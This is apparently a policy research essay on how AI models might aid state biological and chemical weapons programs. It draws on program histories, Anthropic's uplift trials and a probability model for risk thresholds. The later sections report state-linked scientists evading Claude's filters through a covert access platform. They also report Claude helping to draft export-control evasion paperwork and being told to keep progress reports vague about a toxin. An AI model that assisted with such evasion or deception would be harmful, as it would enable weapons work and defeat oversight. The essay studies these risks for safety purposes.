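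After a brief lull, the United States built new laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a large production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas during the Cold War. The military also dropped its policy of using biological weapons only in retaliation. By the 1960s, its scientists had shown in tests that these weapons could be effective in battle. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive program on November 25, 1969.

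| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive program | About 1928 to 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop | Early 1940s to 1969 |
| Staff | About 65,000 in the second generation | About 4,000 at the end of the Second World War |
| Known spending | About $1 billion for a five-year plan approved in 1987 | More than $40 million on facilities and equipment, 1942 to March 1945 |
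| Main institutions | Biopreparat, military institutes and several ministries | Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff Arsenal |
| State of the records | Official documents still secret | Most documents on the 1969 decision public |

Both programs reached stage 4 on the four-stage scale, the United States by the 1960s and the Soviet Union by the 1980s at the latest. The American program is easier to use as a reference because its records are more open, but it closed before genetic engineering existed. A model would look extremely useful to scientists at Fort Detrick in 1969 simply because it contains more than fifty years of later biology. A developer using this program as its reference would have to imagine it with today's textbooks, equipment and trained scientists.

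Cross and Carus write that countries rarely keep stockpiles of biological weapons, and that large programs tend to rely instead on plants that can produce and fill them when needed. A mature program might therefore have fewer filled weapons than Iraq had in January 1991. For biology, "usable weapons" has to include weapons that a state could reliably make at short notice.

Both countries clearly had mature chemical weapons programs as well, and chemical stockpiles are easier to count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons of chemical agent, most of it inherited from the Soviet Union, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tons and finished in 2023. Russia's declared stock was about ten times what Iraq said it had produced in a decade and about thirty times what Syria declared in 2013.

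### How unusual such programs are

Most of the roughly two dozen state biological programs that Cross and Carus counted were tiny compared with the Soviet program. Twenty programs of 100 people each would have employed 2,000 people, about 3% of the Soviet total.

W. Seth Carus's *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017) describes the Soviet and American programs as the largest and most advanced ever organized, and says that most of the others had only crude ways of spreading an agent. The book largely agrees with the later article, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Carus co-wrote the article. The count of two dozen also rests partly on unpublished research.

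Secrecy makes any such count uncertain. For example, many reports mention a possible Taiwanese program in the 1970s and 1980s but give no details. Much more is known about Taiwan's nuclear program, which was equally secret. Programs that historians have missed are probably small, because a small program needs few buildings and has few people who might talk. If so, mature programs are an even smaller share of all programs than the count suggests.

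Staff numbers are only a rough guide to maturity. Cross and Carus name China, North Korea, the Soviet Union and the United States as the few countries with large offensive military programs, but China and North Korea are not known to have matched the other two in spreading agents on a large scale. Rhodesia and South Africa had small programs that used biological agents covertly against guerrillas. Such a program could be mature if its aim is to kill individuals.

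A developer that wants to base a mass-casualty threshold on a mature program therefore has two well-established cases to choose from in more than a century. Because almost no state has built a mature program, there is reason to doubt that one represents states in general. Mature programs are still worth considering, because the Soviet Union alone could probably have done more harm with biological weapons than all the small programs combined. A developer worried mainly about the worst outcome might accept an unusual reference for that reason.

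### Five years at Stepnogorsk

The two large programs also had bottlenecks. The best-described example is the production of the Soviet anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes Stepnogorsk as one of the plants that could not make a weapon from samples and protocols alone.

Even after a team visited from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, the plant needed another three years of experiments and tests to adapt the method, because its equipment, local conditions and staff experience were different. The whole process took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

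If the five years include those three, the staff took about two years to understand the method and three to make it work in their own plant. A perfect substitute for the visiting team, available from the first day, would have saved at most two of the five years unless it also reduced the number of experiments the plant needed. Whether AI can substitute for such a team at all is disputed.

Secrecy probably made the problem worse. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that organizational and social factors held back both large and small programs, and that they matter more in covert programs because secrecy restricts the flow of knowledge. Smithson's interviews with Soviet scientists describe such restrictions. New recruits were surprised to be told not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories. Scientists at the second of four security levels were told that their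 work was purely defensive, and they learned that it was offensive only at the third. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

It is hard to say how much of the delay at Stepnogorsk came from these rules, because the accounts do not include a similar transfer in a more open program for comparison. Some of the delay would have occurred anyway, because the plant differed from the institute. One case also cannot show how long such transfers usually took, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions similar trouble with the Soviet smallpox weapon.

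The publisher's summary of *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) claims more broadly that weapons development rarely achieves the expected results "whatever the magnitude of investment". The Soviet Union is a difficult case for the strongest version of this claim, because it eventually got its weapon at Stepnogorsk. Soviet funding paid for five years of failure and adjustment, although it could not make the transfer quick.

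The same problem would be much more serious for a nascent program. The Soviet Union had the necessary experts and had to get them to Stepnogorsk. If a small country had obtained the same samples and documents, no team would have come to help. Its scientists would have had to work out for themselves what the visitors taught at Stepnogorsk, if they could.

### What the United States says about Russia today

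The American government believes Russia still has an offensive program. In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department concluded that the program had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The department wrote that Russia was "extensively modernizing" Soviet-era sites, including a defense ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. In March 2026, the intelligence agencies judged that Russia, like North Korea, was able to make and use traditional agents.

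These statements are firmer than some earlier official language. In 2021 slides, the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, part of the National Defense University in Washington, noted that the United States could not confirm that past programs had ended, and that no public reporting showed any country maintaining a large program. Both points could still hold today, since an offensive program can be much smaller than the Soviet one.

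The public evidence is thin. The department says the rebuilt sites "could support" an offensive program, but so could a good defensive laboratory. Russia denies that even the Soviet program was offensive, and Zilinskas notes that Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. In 2016, he thought that surviving parts of the Soviet program might become the basis of a third generation.

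American judgments about foreign biological weapons programs have been wrong in both directions. Smithson recounts that British and American officials assumed a nuclear power would not bother with biological weapons, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet institute, defected to Britain in 1989. When Alibek described the Soviet program's advanced work three years later, one American scientist dismissed his account as "sheer fantasy". In 2002, by contrast, American intelligence stated with high confidence that Iraq's biological program was active and more advanced than before 1991. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had no active program.

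Russia today is much harder to place on the scale than the Soviet Union of the 1980s. If the work never really stopped, the program may still be at stage 4. But Yeltsin cut its budget severely in 1992, and a joint program with the United States later demolished the Stepnogorsk plant. A scientist who was 35 in 1992 would be about 69 now. If Russia did not train successors, it has lost some of the skills that made the Soviet program mature, and its program would be closer to a rebuilding one than to the one Alibek left.

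### What a mature program could still gain

A mature program has little use for an explanation of methods that its own scientists developed, but it might still benefit from working faster. If a model saved each of 65,000 employees 1% of their working time, it would free the equivalent of 650 people, more than the staff of six typical biological programs. Yet the gain would look trivial in a test that compared one expert's work with and without the model.

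However, saving scientists time on reading makes little difference when a project is waiting for trial results. Cross and Carus quote a researcher at the University of Cambridge who calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point" because real testing cannot be avoided. The three years of adjustment at Stepnogorsk are an example. But a large program can run many projects at once, so some of its staff could usually use the saved time for other work.

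A state with a mature program might also want to depend on fewer specialists. Experts take years to replace when they retire, and they can defect, which is how Western governments learned most of what they know about the Soviet program. If a model let a program do the same work with half as many senior scientists, the program would be cheaper and easier to hide. No published test seems to measure this benefit, which could matter to a state even if its weapons did not improve.

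AI might help less with coordination than the Soviet experience suggests. A model trained on every institute's files could tell scientists what their colleagues elsewhere had learned, but a security service that forbids scientists to talk to the laboratory next door is unlikely to approve such a model. The program would first have to loosen the secrecy rules that caused much of the problem, and its scientists could then share their findings directly, without AI.

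A mature program would probably gain most from help with new kinds of weapons. The Soviet program had more than forty years of experience when its second generation began, but Soviet biology was well behind the West. According to Zilinskas, this weakness was one reason for the new program, because biologists promised better weapons to persuade the state to invest in genetic engineering. In 1972 the Soviet Union was therefore experienced with traditional biological weapons but a beginner with engineered ones. Expert advice on the new science would have helped it much more than advice on anything it already made.

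The same could happen again with some other technology, if a government wanted the result. Cross and Carus are skeptical that one would, since most countries that tried biological weapons found little military use for them, and they do not think new technology alone will change this. But a mature program that did want a novel weapon might lack the specialists it needed, so Anthropic's current CB-2 definition would not necessarily exclude it. Such a program would also need less help from the model than a nascent program, because it already has production engineers, test sites and people who have turned an agent into a weapon before. Help with the design alone might be enough.

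## Where AI help would add most

A weapons program gains most from an AI model when it lacks something the model can provide. The table lists the main documented obstacle for each program. "Management" includes a government's priorities and its treatment of its scientists.

| Program and date | Stage | Main documented obstacle | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, chemical and biological, 1974 to 1978 | 1 | Fraud, after which the institute closed | Management |
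| Iraq, chemical, 1981 to 1990 | 1, rising to 3 | Dependence on imported chemicals; unstable nerve agents | Materials, possibly expertise |
| Iraq, biological, 1985 to January 1991 | 1, rising to 2 | Low priority at first, then a rush that left no time to design a weapon | Management |
| Syria, chemical, 1970s and 1980s | 1, rising to 2 | Too few people who could run a plant; dependence on foreign supplies | Expertise and materials |
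| Syria, chemical, 2014 to 2024 | Uncertain | Loss of declared stocks and plants | Materials |
| North Korea, chemical, 2026 | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| North Korea, biological, 2026 | Anywhere from 1 to 3 | Unknown, though sanctions limit contact with foreign specialists | Possibly expertise |
| Soviet Union, biological, 1930s and 1940s | Uncertain | Arrests of scientists and repeated moves | Management |
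| Soviet Union, biological, about 1972 | Experienced with natural agents, 1 for engineered ones | Biology well behind the West | Expertise |
| Soviet Union, biological, 1980s | 4 | Five years to reproduce a weapon at a new plant | Expertise at the plant, probably made worse by secrecy |
| United States, biological, 1960s | 4 | Occasional contamination, which did not prevent usable weapons | Expertise, to a minor degree |

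Management was the main obstacle in three of these eleven entries, and governments caused much of the trouble. Iraq neglected biology for years and then rushed it, while Stalin's secret police arrested some of the most knowledgeable people. A model could have advised Iraq's biologists on their experiments but could not have made their government take an interest sooner.

The lack of expertise is clearest in Syria's early chemical program and in the Soviet move to genetic engineering, two programs at very different levels of maturity. The experts Stepnogorsk needed existed but worked elsewhere.

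Iraq, Syria, the Soviet Union and the United States all had foreign help, so history is not a good guide to how far a state could get with advice only from an AI model.

The table probably understates how often programs lacked expertise. Material shortages leave records such as purchase orders and refused export licenses, and fraud may lead to an investigation, but scientists rarely write down what they do not know. The effects of secrecy are equally hard to trace, which may be why no entry lists it as the main obstacle.

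### What experts gained in trials

Much of the public evidence on skilled users comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said a model would meet its CBRN-4 threshold if it could make a "second-tier" state bioweapons program as sophisticated and successful as a first-tier one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the actors involved, partly because it could not get the information. It tested individual scientists instead and treated the results as indirect evidence.

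Participants with PhD-level training each wrote a step-by-step laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group had an AI model, while a control group had only the internet. Nobody carried the procedures out. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the scoring scheme, which included 18 possible critical failures. Any one of them would probably make a procedure useless.

| Model | Average score with the model (maximum 1) | Control score (calculated) | Multiple of control score | Average critical failures with the model |
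|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Anthropic had announced in advance that it would treat a score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4.5 met neither threshold but came very close to the first.

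That near miss means little, because the groups were small and the written results include no confidence intervals. Anthropic later said the Opus 4.5 trial had ten people with the model and eleven without. If one of the ten who had the model had scored a tenth of the scale higher, the multiple would have reached 2. The comparison with Opus 4 is also uneven, because participants had two days in that trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. The extra time may have raised the control group's score too, which would lower the multiple.

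A multiple also has a ceiling, because no score can exceed 1. The control group scored 0.34, so even if everyone with a model had answered perfectly, the multiple would have been only 2.9. If experienced weapons scientists scored 0.8 without help, a model could raise their score by at most a quarter, however much time it saved them. A marker of 2 therefore suits people who start with large gaps in their knowledge, but a mature program could never reach it, even if the model helped.

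Anthropic reported a different trial in Opus 4's system card in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times as high, well below the multiple of 5 that Anthropic thought would create significant additional risk. But each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of both margins the multiple ranges from 1.3 to 6.3. The virology trial that included Opus 4.5 had groups of similar size, so its result may be about as uncertain.

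### Stronger models in 2026

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the virology task to 18 biologists, 12 with the model and six with only the internet. All had PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense work. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

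Mythos Preview also did the task alone five times. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, and each attempt scored at least as well as the median biologist who had used it. The biologists therefore seem to have added little in this trial, which did not include any laboratory work. If the result held for real laboratory work, a program could use less experienced staff.

Anthropic's marker from November 2025 was fewer than 4.5, so an average of 4.3 would have met it. By the time Anthropic published the result, it had changed the marker to fewer than 1.8 because the virus was known and had a published procedure. It had warned in November that it might revise the original marker, which it considered highly conservative.

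The new marker makes sense for a threshold about novel weapons. But the old one belonged to CBRN-4, the threshold about state programs, and Mythos Preview reached it within about two months of Anthropic dropping that threshold. That result alone would not have shown that the model met CBRN-4, because Anthropic had called the marker only a signal. It would still have been awkward for Anthropic, which had found CBRN-4 hard to rule out even for Opus 4.5.

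Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the help that Mythos Preview gave them, from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, which stood for rare insights from a world-leading expert. Several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice mistakes outside their own field.

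By contrast, an older OpenAI trial, published in January 2024, found larger gains for experts than for students. It tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 was much weaker than current models. But the pattern is plausible, because a user needs some knowledge to ask good questions and recognize bad answers.

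Both findings could be right if the largest gains go to people with solid general training who lack a particular specialty. Many nascent programs would have such staff. But another of Anthropic's trials suggests that general training may not be enough. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview, and graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The model elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them. Experts in the relevant fields consistently arrived at largely feasible plans, and Anthropic concluded that the model was a powerful multiplier of abilities people already had.

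Mythos Preview also did well at narrower design work. A test by the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics required it to analyze a small set of measurements and design RNA sequences that would perform better. Its average score was higher than those of three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test since 2018. Anthropic considered this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences. A mature program could probably make more use of this ability than a nascent one because it has the staff and facilities to test many designs.

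In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a group that would include most governments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the case for keeping the next version below CB-2 depended on tests with people, in which the model showed weak strategic judgment and gave poorly calibrated advice. Such tests are small and slow to repeat, and Anthropic has already introduced Claude Mythos 5.2.

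### Why no trial resembles a state program

Chan and colleagues reviewed the largest public trial in a working laboratory, a randomized study of 153 novices that used models from mid-2025 and a series of tasks based on work with viruses. About four participants with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five of those with only the internet (6.6%). This difference is too small to show whether the model helped.

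The researchers also estimated that, across all the tasks, novices with a model succeeded at about 1.4 times the rate of those without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a somewhat lower success rate with a model to one more than twice as high.

The conditions in this study and in Anthropic's virology trial are far from those in a state program. The novices in this study did real laboratory work but lacked the training a government would want in its recruits, while Anthropic's participants had that training but only wrote a document. Anthropic stressed that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect procedure and its execution. No published trial seems to have compared experts' laboratory work with and without a model.

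A program with 50 people each working 1,800 hours a year has 450,000 working hours in five years, while each participant in the Mythos Preview trial had 16 hours. A program can also try a procedure, see it fail and correct it.

The graders considered a procedure with four critical failures and one with nine both unusable, but a state program might find and fix the errors one at a time. If each error took two months, the program would lose 8 months with the better procedure and 18 with the worse one. The model would have saved ten months without producing a procedure that worked. The two-month figure is invented, and some errors would take much longer to find. Still, a trial that ends with a written document cannot measure this kind of gain.

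The trials also leave out most of the obstacles in the table. Participants worked alone, so the trials did not test whether a model can replace knowledge that a team shares. Nor did participants face corrupt managers, blocked shipments, or a security service that forbade them to talk to colleagues. A model could improve every scientist's written work and still make little difference to a program with those problems.

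### Scientists at state institutions already use models

There is also evidence from real users, though it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

The most suspicious case began in May 2026 with a grant application for altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests related to the application. The company then found that the requests would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many of the scientists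 were virologists, with links to both civilian and military institutions.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters limited this work to some of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic said gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for a state-associated disease laboratory in about an hour. The other two cases involved state-supported research on venoms and toxins, with largely medical aims. One of those scientists told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identities of a toxin and a viral protein.

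Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some could also have had harmful uses.

None of this proves that a weapons program used Claude. Anthropic said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and it did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It drew a comparison with the Soviet organization Biopreparat, where most researchers did not know that their work served an offensive program. If such a scientist used a model today, even someone who read every conversation might not be able to tell what the work was for.

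Press coverage has blurred this caveat. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic had used that phrase about its model evaluations. Evaluations can show that a model is able to help develop a weapon, but not that anybody would use it to do so. The cases are instead evidence that scientists connected with states want these models enough to evade the controls on them.

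The scientists in these cases had their own expertise, and at least some had money and well-equipped laboratories. The bird flu researcher's group probably also had samples of the virus. The scientists mainly used Claude to plan, analyze and write faster, which is closer to what a mature program would gain than to what a beginner would. But Anthropic can only report the users it detects, and a program with inexperienced staff might behave differently.

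After Anthropic banned the platform operator's accounts, the operator was back within days and modified the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. These users could therefore still get AI help when one developer refused. A developer that uses the internet of 2023 as its baseline may overstate what its model adds, because such a scientist can already use a competitor's model.

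The clearest example in Anthropic's report of a model replacing missing staff involves conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen had rocket hardware and used Claude instead of software engineers to develop guidance software, assigning different roles to several copies of the model. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

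This group had money and materials but was short of one kind of expertise, so a model should add a great deal to a program like this. Biology is a harder case, however, because a model can write and test software by itself but can't handle samples or notice that something in a laboratory looks wrong.

### How much of the missing knowledge can be written down

How much a model can help a program that lacks expertise depends partly on whether that expertise can be put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that much of it can, and that safety assessments are wrong to treat tacit knowledge as a strong barrier. They cite people who carried out difficult technical tasks without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also argue that a language model can describe the elements of a successful biological weapons effort.

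Historians of weapons programs reply that the main obstacles were organization and practice. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, knowledge belongs partly to teams and becomes useful only through repeated work in a particular place. The experts Anthropic surveyed were similarly divided. They generally agreed that tacit knowledge was important, but some thought it might be overstated as a barrier.

The two sides tend to have different kinds of success in mind. A terrorist needs to make only one crude weapon, and many failed attempts beforehand may not matter, while a state that wants an arsenal has to make the same weapon repeatedly and in quantity, even as staff change. Someone could succeed once by following written instructions and still be far from reliable production, which is stage 2 on the scale.

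Brent and McKelvey's view explains much of Iraq's experience. Its chemists mostly copied known methods, and its biologists went from the published literature to bulk production in about five years. Neither group needed visiting foreign weapons designers. The chemists did have to fill gaps in the written sources by experiment. A model that could suggest why an experiment had failed might have shortened that work, and current models have shown they can provide practical knowledge of this kind.

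Stepnogorsk is the historians' strongest case. The plant had samples, extensive protocols and eventually help from the weapon's designers, yet it took five years to reproduce the weapon. A lack of written information cannot explain this. Staff could have asked a model about each new failure, which they could not do with the protocols. But they could also ask the visiting designers, who knew far more about this weapon than a model would.

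Syria's decision to send young scientists to West Germany also supports the historians, though less strongly. Its government evidently thought running a chemical plant was worth learning in person. That doesn't prove that books and good advice would have failed, since Syria could send people abroad and had little reason to try the harder route of learning without travel.

Some of the evidence supports neither side. The fraud at Iraq's first institute was a failure of organization, which fits the historians' account, but it isn't evidence about whether knowledge can be written down. The instability of Iraq's nerve agents is also ambiguous, because its chemists may have lacked explanations, practice, or a reason to worry about storage in wartime.

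Anthropic's trials give some support to Brent and McKelvey. People who used better models wrote better procedures, so at least part of what specialists know reaches users as text. The trials can't settle the rest of the dispute because nobody tested whether the procedures worked. Researchers would need to follow skilled teams in a laboratory for months, with and without a model, and count how often they could repeat a result.

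For now, it seems reasonable to expect a model to help most with a program's early technical learning and less with the move to dependable production. Brent and McKelvey's argument is strongest for scientists who are still learning known methods, as Iraq's were, while the historians' argument becomes stronger once a program has to transfer those methods to a factory.

### Programs in which expertise is the missing part

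A model should therefore help most where a program already has money, facilities and materials but lacks expertise. If materials are missing as well, the program may learn faster but still have to wait for them, as in the example of a rebuilding program in Syria. If the government isn't interested or the managers are stealing the budget, better advice may not change anything.

Among the nascent programs with good records, Iraq's biological program after 1985 comes closest to the kind that AI would help most. It had money and could borrow laboratories and munitions from the chemical program, but only a few Iraqis understood large-scale production with micro-organisms. Good advice could have shortened the technical work, though it would have done little about the rush of 1990.

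Other nascent programs are weaker examples of where AI help would add most. Syria's early chemical program needed expertise but also depended on foreign chemicals and equipment, so a model would have solved only part of its problem. The Iraqi institute of the 1970s had staff with foreign doctorates, but fraud still ruined it. North Korea's biological program might gain a lot from AI help if it is weak, since the state has money and, according to the State Department, modern genetic tools. It would gain much less if it already has usable weapons or mainly lacks equipment.

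The condition about materials may become less strict. Anthropic found a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to find intermediaries and draft paperwork that would get around European export controls. Iraq used brokers and false paperwork for the same purpose in the late 1980s. A model that does this work well could make an embargo somewhat easier to evade, which would help a program whose suppliers had cut it off, even if its scientists had nothing to learn from the model.

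Maturity is therefore only a rough guide to which programs would gain. A nascent program is more likely than a mature one to lack expertise, but it is also more likely to lack materials, facilities and competent management, and a model does much less to provide those. A mature program can also lack expertise when it attempts something new. The Soviet Union in 1972 had factories, money and experienced weapons scientists, and it met the condition better than most beginners would.

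## How the choice of reference state moves the threshold

An AI model adds little to a program that already has the expertise it needs or to one that lacks everything else it needs. A simple calculation illustrates how strongly these two limits affect a threshold. Its inputs are invented, so the pattern of the results matters more than the figures.

### A program's chances with and without AI

Suppose a program succeeds only if its expertise is good enough and everything else is too, including materials, equipment, money and management. Let *k* be the chance that its expertise suffices and *m* the chance that everything else does. If the two are independent, the chance of success is

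$$P = k \times m$$

An AI model closes a fraction *g* of the gap in expertise, which raises *k* to *k* + *g*(1 − *k*). At *g* = 0 the model is useless, and at *g* = 1 it supplies all the missing expertise. It does nothing for *m*. The program's chance of success therefore rises by

$$\Delta P = g\,(1-k)\,m$$

The gain is large only when *k* is low and *m* is high. The table compares three invented programs when an AI model closes half the gap (*g* = 0.5).

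| Program | *k* | *m* | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor beginner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Well-funded beginner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Mature program | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The well-funded beginner gains 32 percentage points, the poorly funded beginner 8 and the mature program a little over 2. Both beginners are nascent programs with the same expertise, yet the well-funded one gains four times as much. Even perfect advice could not raise the poorly funded beginner's chances above 20%, because four times out of five something other than a lack of expertise would stop it.

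### Two meanings of "substantial"

A developer also has to decide how large a gain counts as substantial. It could use a doubling rule, under which a model crosses the threshold by doubling the program's chance of success, or a ten-point rule, under which the model has to raise that chance by ten percentage points. The table shows the value of *g* at which a model would cross each threshold.

| Program | Doubling rule | Ten-point rule |
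|---|---|---|
| Poor beginner | 0.25 | About 0.63 |
| Well-funded beginner | 0.25 | About 0.16 |
| Mature program | Never | Never |

If each year's models closed another tenth of the original gap, a developer using the ten-point rule would reach its threshold in a little over a year and a half with the well-funded beginner as its reference, and in more than six years with the poor beginner. Under the doubling rule, it would take two and a half years with either reference.

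The doubling rule sets the same threshold for the beginners because it depends only on expertise. A model crosses it when *g* equals *k*/(1 − *k*), whatever the value of *m*. The poor beginner would meet the rule if its chance of success rose from 4% to 8%, although it would still fail 92% of the time. If a program's expertise is already more likely than not to suffice, even perfect advice cannot double its chance of success. The ten-point rule also depends on *m*, but the mature program cannot meet it either, because perfect advice would add less than five points.

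Published proposals have used both percentage-point gains and multiples. GovAI's study of lone attackers considers an AI model that lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus in the laboratory. The study estimates that about 1% could do so without the model, so the share would rise about elevenfold, to 11%. For a state program that starts at 40%, the same ten-point gain would be a modest improvement.

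Anterola and colleagues prefer a ratio, suggesting that a future biological threshold might apply when AI at least doubles the chance of success in the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. They would count the gain only if it came mainly from the stages that are now bottlenecks, because better information helps little while physical obstacles remain. That is true of the absolute gain, but if the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance, even if it remains tiny. A ratio therefore needs some restriction like theirs, or a minimum chance of success, to keep a program that is almost certain to fail from meeting the threshold.

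### When the weapons differ in harm

So far the mature program has been making weapons it already knows how to make, but it might instead want a new kind of weapon, where its experience helps less. Suppose AI raises its chance of getting one from 1% to 3%. The model easily crosses the threshold under the doubling rule, since the chance has tripled, but falls far short under the ten-point rule. If *m* is still 0.95, the model has to close only about 2% of the gap in expertise to produce this change.

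Whether two percentage points matter depends on the weapon. Anterola and colleagues take expected harm as their basic quantity:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

AI's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Here, the beginner's weapon is assumed to do one unit of harm, and each program gets one attempt.

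| Program | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded beginner, known weapon | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Mature program, new weapon | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Mature program, new weapon | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |

The two programs are equally worrying recipients of AI help when the new weapon is 16 times as harmful. Above that factor the mature program is more worrying, and below it the beginner is. It is easy to imagine a contagious agent being 16 times as harmful as a chemical weapon, but it is less clear that an improved version of a weapon the state already has would be.

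Some data on terrorism suggest that rare, severe attacks deserve a lot of weight. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier estimates in which a chemical or biological terrorist attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely, and so contributes roughly three times as much expected harm. But these estimates describe terrorists, and the paper calls its extension of them to far larger death tolls "naive". States choose their weapons differently, and there are too few cases to fit a similar curve for them.

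Beginners matter more when the number of attempts is counted, because they outnumber mature programs. If there were eight well-funded beginners for every mature program, a new weapon would have to be 128 times as harmful for the mature program to matter more. With eight poor beginners, it would have to be 32 times as harmful. Eight is already a high estimate, since Cross and Carus found no more than ten biological programs active at once.

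### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most serious omission is time. *P* is the chance of success within some fixed period, so a mature program that would have succeeded in that period anyway shows no gain from succeeding two years sooner. This biases the calculation against the mature reference.

It also assumes that every program gets the same *g* from the same model. In Anthropic's trials, people with relevant expertise often made better use of a model than people without that expertise. If the beginner closed only a quarter of its gap, its added expected harm would fall from 0.32 to 0.16, and the mature program's added expected harm would be larger even if its weapon were only ten times as harmful.

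Other simplifications make the poor beginner look safer than it is. AI might help with purchasing or paperwork and so raise *m*. A program may also have several ways around an obstacle, and Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying single-route chances understates the chance of success when a failed route leaves others open. For example, two independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation to turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which would move part of *m* into *k*.

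The number of attempts may also change, because a government that had thought it couldn't build biological weapons might start a program once good advice was available. Similarly, in the scenario in GovAI's study, AI doubles the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year.

Better inputs would be hard to get. Anterola and colleagues write that for biology none of the three terms in the formula is observable, since sophisticated modern attacks have essentially not happened, and experts' estimates can't be checked against outcomes. GovAI's central estimate is that AI help would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. But the 90% ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar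 medians and also wide ranges. A comparable estimate for states would have far fewer actors to average over and less public information about each.

### The case for a nascent reference

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for using a nascent state program as the reference, so the argument here is reconstructed from the calculation and the program histories.

The main advantage of a nascent reference is early warning, which gives a developer time to build safeguards. In the calculation, a model crosses the ten-point threshold for a well-funded beginner when it has closed only a sixth of the gap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends leaving a margin of safety for errors in estimating risk, with thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that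 err toward safety when data are scarce. A nascent reference fits that advice. If tests could only place *g* between 0.1 and 0.4, a cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed.

The burden of an early threshold falls largely on legitimate science. A new weapons program and a new vaccine laboratory lack mostly the same things, so a model that closes a sixth of the gap for one will do about the same for the other. Anthropic ran into this problem with its February 2026 wording. Many existing models met that threshold if it was read literally. If crossing the threshold means blocking whole areas of biology, a developer may lose much of the benefit of its models to stop a weapons program that might not exist.

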